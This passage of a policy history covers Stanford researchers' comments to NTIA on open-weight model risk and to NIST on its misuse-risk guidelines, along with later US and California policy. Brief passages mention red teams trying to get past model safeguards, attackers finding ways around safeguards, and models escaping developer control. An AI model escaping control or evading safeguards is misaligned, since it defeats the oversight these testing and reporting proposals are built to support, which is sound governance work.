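Kapoor and colleagues accepted that release is irreversible and listed this as a distinguishing property of open models. They replied that a cautious policy has to be compared with real closed models, whose safeguards also fail, and that limits on open models would hinder defenders and safety researchers too. These are good reasons not to treat closed models as safe, but they don't solve the problem of timing. The framework also has trouble with this problem. Its stated limits are that it doesn't cover risks nobody has yet thought of and can't weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out scenarios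 in which AI escapes human control.

NTIA's answer was better than the signers'. It expected open models to match the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years, so tests of closed models could give early warning of what open models would later be able to do. This works only if someone runs the tests and the delay is long enough for the government to act on the results.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed acting sooner. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) has the same date as the Stanford letter and 23 signers. The group wanted "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release. A developer might give access to more people in stages, or let outsiders study a model on a controlled platform without handing over the weights. It would have to share information with the people testing the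 model. The group still opposed wholesale restrictions and wanted policy to favor openness, and it admitted that controlled access could be slow. Rishi Bommasani, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed both letters, so they presumably saw no contradiction. The letters differ on how much developers should have to do before anyone has shown a marginal risk.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA (2024) announced its report on 30 July under a headline about supporting open models, but the report itself is more guarded. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restricting them in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching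 it. The government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

NTIA's report relies heavily on marginal risk and defines it more strictly than the letter does. It counts a risk only if the risk is greater for open models than for closed models and other technologies. For decisions about restricting weights, the risk must also exceed that from open models already available. NTIA applied the same test to benefits, which the Stanford signers had not done.

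Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense for a single decision, since banning a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already online. Over many decisions, though, each new model might pass the test by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total risk could keep growing. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

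NTIA agreed with Stanford that open models added to the risk of abusive sexual imagery beyond what closed models and older tools already posed. This was the clearest harm from open models, but the image models responsible were too small to count as dual-use foundation models, the category Biden had asked NTIA to study. The executive order defined those as having at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models responsible, had 860 million.

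NTIA cited the Stanford work several times. One endnote quotes the letter's definition of marginal risk and lists the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and another cites the December 2023 brief. NTIA also mistakenly credited the Working Group with a paragraph from the Stanford letter.

These citations prove that the agency read the work, but not that the letter changed its mind. The agency had received 332 comments, and it had already asked about the comparison with closed models in February. The endnote quotes 17 comments in favor of considering marginal risk, including those from Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which all employed co-authors of the paper. The Johns Hopkins comment credits the paper by name. The researchers probably had more influence by giving many commenters a shared vocabulary than through the letter alone.

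### DeepSeek and the argument about China

NTIA judged in July 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It warned that this might change if models became much better at multi-step reasoning. Six months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model with open weights. The leading open models had soon surpassed those on which NTIA, and Stanford before it, had based their findings, though this doesn't show that R1 was dangerous.

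R1 also changed the political debate. Withers had assumed the United States was ahead and that China would gain more from American releases, and he suggested discouraging the release of the most advanced models while the lead lasted. In 2025, people increasingly worried that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models.

Stanford's argument also changed when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Stanford HAI (2025) replied on 15 March with a letter calling open innovation "a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness". The authors opposed broad restrictions and rigid liability rules, as the NTIA signers had, and still wanted targeted safeguards. But their section on open models does not mention marginal risk. They argued that restrictions would isolate American developers, do little to slow China and leave other countries more dependent on Chinese models.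 They also left out most of the earlier letter's caveats about the benefits.

This is still a kind of marginal reasoning, which compares American models with Chinese open models. If a foreign model can already be used to do the same harm, suppressing an American one achieves little. The argument is weaker for an American model more capable than any already available.

The government's policy moved in the same direction, becoming more permissive without any new finding that the risks were low. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, the Action Plan of July 2025 made open models a strategic asset, and OpenAI released open-weight language models a month later, its first in almost six years. The article reports on *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and co-authors, and quotes them as saying that competition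 with China had probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open models.

The brief also shows how far Chinese models had spread. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63 percent of newly adapted models were built on Chinese ones, The Decoder reports. Singapore's national AI program used Qwen, and American companies were adopting Chinese models too. Meinhardt and Nong warned that this could affect AI safety, competition and which countries depend on which suppliers. They advised policymakers to study how people use the models before acting. Their advice is closer to the 2024 letter, which insisted on evidence, than the Action Plan letter was.

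They saw no guarantee that Beijing would keep supporting open releases. Webster (2026) reported in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases were still coming in August 2026, and noted that anyone with enough computing power could use such models for cyberattacks. That month Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) described a debate over open models in Washington and Silicon Valley, and put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at a few percent. As the gap narrows, NTIA has less of the time that its policy of watching and waiting depended on.

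In the article, James Landay of Stanford HAI says the debate is framed wrongly because science and society need models that are fully open source. The NTIA signers had conceded in 2024 that some research needs more than a model's weights. Landay's position is closer to the stricter definition of open source in the letter that Stanford and Princeton researchers sent NTIA in 2023.

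## What did they want NIST to ask of AI developers?

NIST requested comments at least three times while carrying out its tasks under the executive order. Only one of the replies on record is known to have Stanford authors.

The first request covered all of NIST's tasks and closed on 2 February 2024. NIST lists 242 replies, including letters from Anthropic, OpenAI and UC Berkeley, but none from Stanford, HAI, CRFM or RegLab. A Stanford scholar could still have written one of the 13 anonymous comments.

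On 29 April 2024, NIST requested comments on four drafts by 2 June (Federal Register, 2024). One draft, AI 600-1, profiled the risks of generative AI and was meant to accompany NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. NIST's list of comments on that draft includes an entry dated 2 June and marked only "Stanford", with no author or group named. HAI's publications page has no matching letter, so the authorship remains unknown. NIST's list for another of the drafts, on AI-generated content, has no Stanford entry.

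On 26 July 2024, NIST finalized AI 600-1 and published a new draft, AI 800-1, as Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports. AI 800-1 was the AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse, and five Stanford authors replied to it on 9 September, the last day for comments.

### What the draft asked of developers

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) set out voluntary guidelines for companies that build powerful models. The guidelines covered deliberate misuse, such as making weapons, attacking computer systems or generating sexual images of real people, but not accidents or bias.

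Before building a model, a developer would list who might misuse it and how, estimate its abilities from those of similar models, and decide how much risk was too much. It would protect the model from theft, and stop development if it could not protect it well enough. Then it would test the model for dangerous abilities and have "red teams" act as attackers and try to get past its safeguards. It would release the model only if the risk was under control, watch for misuse afterward, and publish regular reports. For each practice, NIST listed records that a developer could share to show what it had done.

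Stanford's comments supported this approach. Their three main recommendations were about letting outsiders check a developer's tests, letting outsiders run their own tests, and finding out what happens after release.

### Tests that others can repeat

NIST wanted developers to describe each test "in enough detail to reproduce it", but didn't say how much detail was enough. Stanford HAI warned that developers would interpret the phrase differently and might leave out something essential. It wanted NIST to list the details needed: the prompts, the settings under which the model ran, any other model that graded the answers, and how the developer collected and prepared the test data.

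They thought a written description of a test would often be insufficient, because small details can change the result. For evidence of current practice, they cited the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at CRFM and elsewhere score companies on what they disclose. In that edition, only three of 14 major developers had run tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. Bommasani and Liang, who co-wrote the letter, also worked on the index.

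Stanford's comments therefore called for developers to release test code and data, ideally to everyone. A company with trade secrets to protect could release part of the code, such as the part that turns test questions into prompts. Other researchers could then repeat and improve the tests. Developers also see how people use their models, which academics usually can't, so tests built on that knowledge would be especially useful to share.

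A model can score well because its training data included the test questions. NIST had told developers to avoid such overlap and measure what remained, and the authors wanted developers to publish the measurement too. This request is in some tension with the previous one, because test data that anyone can download is more likely to end up in the next model's training data. Publishing tests for weapons-related abilities might also help malicious actors. The authors accepted that developers would have to weigh reproducibility against the risk of exploitation, but did not suggest how.

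### Outsiders who choose their own tests

The Stanford commenters wanted third-party evaluation, in which independent people decide what to test, mainly because a developer's own tests cover only what the developer chose to look for, even if they are perfectly reproducible.

Looking for dangerous behavior often means breaking a company's terms of service, and the company can close the researcher's account or sue. Stanford HAI pointed to legal threats against computer security researchers, and to social media platforms whose terms had hampered research. NIST's draft already recommended a "safe harbor", a company's published promise not to sue or restrict researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy on disclosing flaws.

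They wanted NIST to specify what a developer's promise to protect good-faith researchers should contain. The developer would say what information is enough to show good faith, which of its terms don't apply to good-faith research, and whether it expects advance notice of the findings. It would also have to justify any action against a researcher and allow an appeal. These details matter because the company decides who is acting in good faith, and a vague promise gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Companies need clear criteria too, since someone trying to extract weapons instructions could also claim to be doing research.

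Stanford's comments recommended that outside tests themselves be reproducible. The example given was Anthropic's work with Gryphon, a biosecurity firm, to measure whether a model could help with biological attacks. Other scientists would have more reason to trust the results if they could examine the method. But this is also the kind of test that would be most dangerous to publish in full, so it may only be practical to give access to a few vetted scientists.

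### What happens after release

Third, they recommended monitoring how people use a model after its release. They suggested that developers publish aggregate usage figures for each of a model's distribution channels, much as social media companies report how common harmful content is on their platforms.

They also asked NIST to endorse adverse event reporting for AI. In medicine, doctors and patients report suspected harms from drugs already on sale, and regulators look for patterns. In November 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee, on which Ho sat, had recommended piloting such a system for AI. The system would also suit open models, because victims and others who notice the harm could report it. It would be better at revealing new kinds of harm than at showing how common they are, since many scam victims, for example, never learn that the scammer used AI.

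Developers would also repeat their risk assessments after release, because people keep finding new ways to get around safeguards and improve a model's performance. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at hard problems without changing its weights.

That is why they wanted developers to treat a test result as a "lower bound" on what a model can do. A tester may not have found the best way to use the model, and an attacker with more time might. They cited a study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the prompt altered a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was the study's most extreme result, from a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, so it shouldn't be read as a typical margin of error, but it does show that a single badly formatted test can be very misleading.

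A test score can overstate what a model can do, so it is not always a lower bound on the model's capability. This happens when the model has memorized the answers, as Stanford's comments noted in discussing overlap between training and test data. NIST's draft also warned that cheap tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests fail to confirm. A high score on a dangerous task may therefore need further checking, though a low score is still only weak evidence of safety.

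### Wider requests, and what other commenters wanted

They made three broader requests. They wanted similar guidance for other companies in the supply chain, such as those that build products on a model, because developers are not always best placed to prevent harm. They wanted guidance on risks other than misuse. And they asked NIST to state that its guidelines should not discourage anyone from releasing an open model unless there is evidence of marginal risk. They had urged the same standard on NTIA.

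Industry groups were more critical. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, objected to NIST's suggestion that a developer might stop work on a model with significant misuse risk. It argued that such caution would have prevented much of America's industrial development, that existing law already covered misuse, and that only Congress could regulate AI development. The point about Congress is weak because the guidelines were voluntary, although courts and customers can come to treat voluntary guidance as the expected standard. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, objected on the more practical ground that methods for measuring misuse risk were immature. It wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. The Stanford authors also criticized vague instructions, but they wanted more detail, while SIIA wanted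 lower expectations.

Some safety groups wanted broader guidelines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the danger of AI that escapes human control. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI welcomed the draft but asked for future guidance on accidents and on AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, responded by asking NIST to reorganize the draft's objectives around the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

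### What NIST changed

The AI Safety Institute published a second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. The table compares its main text with the first draft on each of Stanford's requests.

| Stanford request | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name what others need to repeat a test | "Enough detail to reproduce it" | Adds data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters and evaluator models |
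| Release test code and data | A representative subset of the data | The same |
| Publish the overlap between training and test data | Avoid and measure it | The same |
| Spell out the safe harbor | No lawsuits or bans for good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure policy | The same promise, still without appeals |
| Adverse event reporting | Send verified reports of misuse to incident databases | Also lets the public report misuse to developers |
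| Reassess risk after release | Adjust risk thresholds as threats change | Update assessments with evidence from real use, and publish tests done after release |
| Allow for better prompting | Account for attackers who put in more effort than testers | Also adjust prompts, software and training to get the model's best performance |
| Guide other companies | Brief mention | Suggested steps for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
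| Cover risks other than misuse | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Protect open release | Compare the model with tools attackers already have | Covers only marginal risk |

The Stanford letter had listed the five items in the first row in the same order, so NIST probably took them from there, though it does not give a source. The other changes could have come from many people. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits more than 70 experts and highlights marginal risk, open models and the supply chain among its changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, also says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

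NIST adopted the standard for open models requested in Stanford's comments, but did not fully rule out discouraging such models. It still suggested that developers consider offering a model through their own servers before releasing its weights, so they can learn about its effects while they can still withdraw it.

NIST also weakened some parts of the draft that supported outside scrutiny. The first version told developers to use red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent". The second made independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. NIST also dropped its recommendation that developers share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could publicly disclose any failings. It no longer asked developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat, which brought the draft closer to what industry critics wanted.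 The new draft explained more clearly how to document a test, as the Stanford comments had requested, but it gave developers more freedom to keep the testing in-house.

### What became of the guidelines and the institute

President Trump revoked the executive order five days after the second draft appeared. NIST had also based the guidelines on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, and kept the comment period open until 15 March. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium replied in support of the new draft and asked for more work on specialized AI tools for designing chemicals and organisms (EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (2025)).

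In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It kept the job of testing models and working with companies through voluntary agreements, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

No final version of AI 800-1 appears to have followed. A March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* describes AI 800-1 as an active initiative as of August 2025. The government has continued to work on monitoring AI after release. NIST published a report on gaps in that monitoring in March 2026, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned online guide.

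### What developers do now

Developers still meet only some of the requests in the letter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Lead author Alexander Wan had also signed the letter.

Companies changed less than the fall suggests, because the researchers had also rewritten the indicators and added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

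Most companies published tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Only some let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Wan and colleagues also found little openness about how people use the models or about the models' effects. A company selling mainly to businesses can disclose much more, since IBM scored 95. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. The researchers suspected that these companies wanted to avoid a bad score but had little reason to seek a very good one.

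The index measures disclosure, so a company may do more outside testing than its score reflects. Wan and colleagues did not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of these subjects and raised the possibility of legislation.

Some laws now require part of what the letter recommended. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. According to Stanford HAI, Rob Reich of HAI and Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley gave the California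 Department of Technology recommendations on implementing the act's transparency requirements in September 2026.

The California system resembles adverse event reporting but covers much less. It defines critical incidents mainly as catastrophic harm, stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, and models that escape their developers' control. An ordinary scam or a fake sexual image would not count. The act protects employees who report dangers but does not create a safe harbor for outside researchers.
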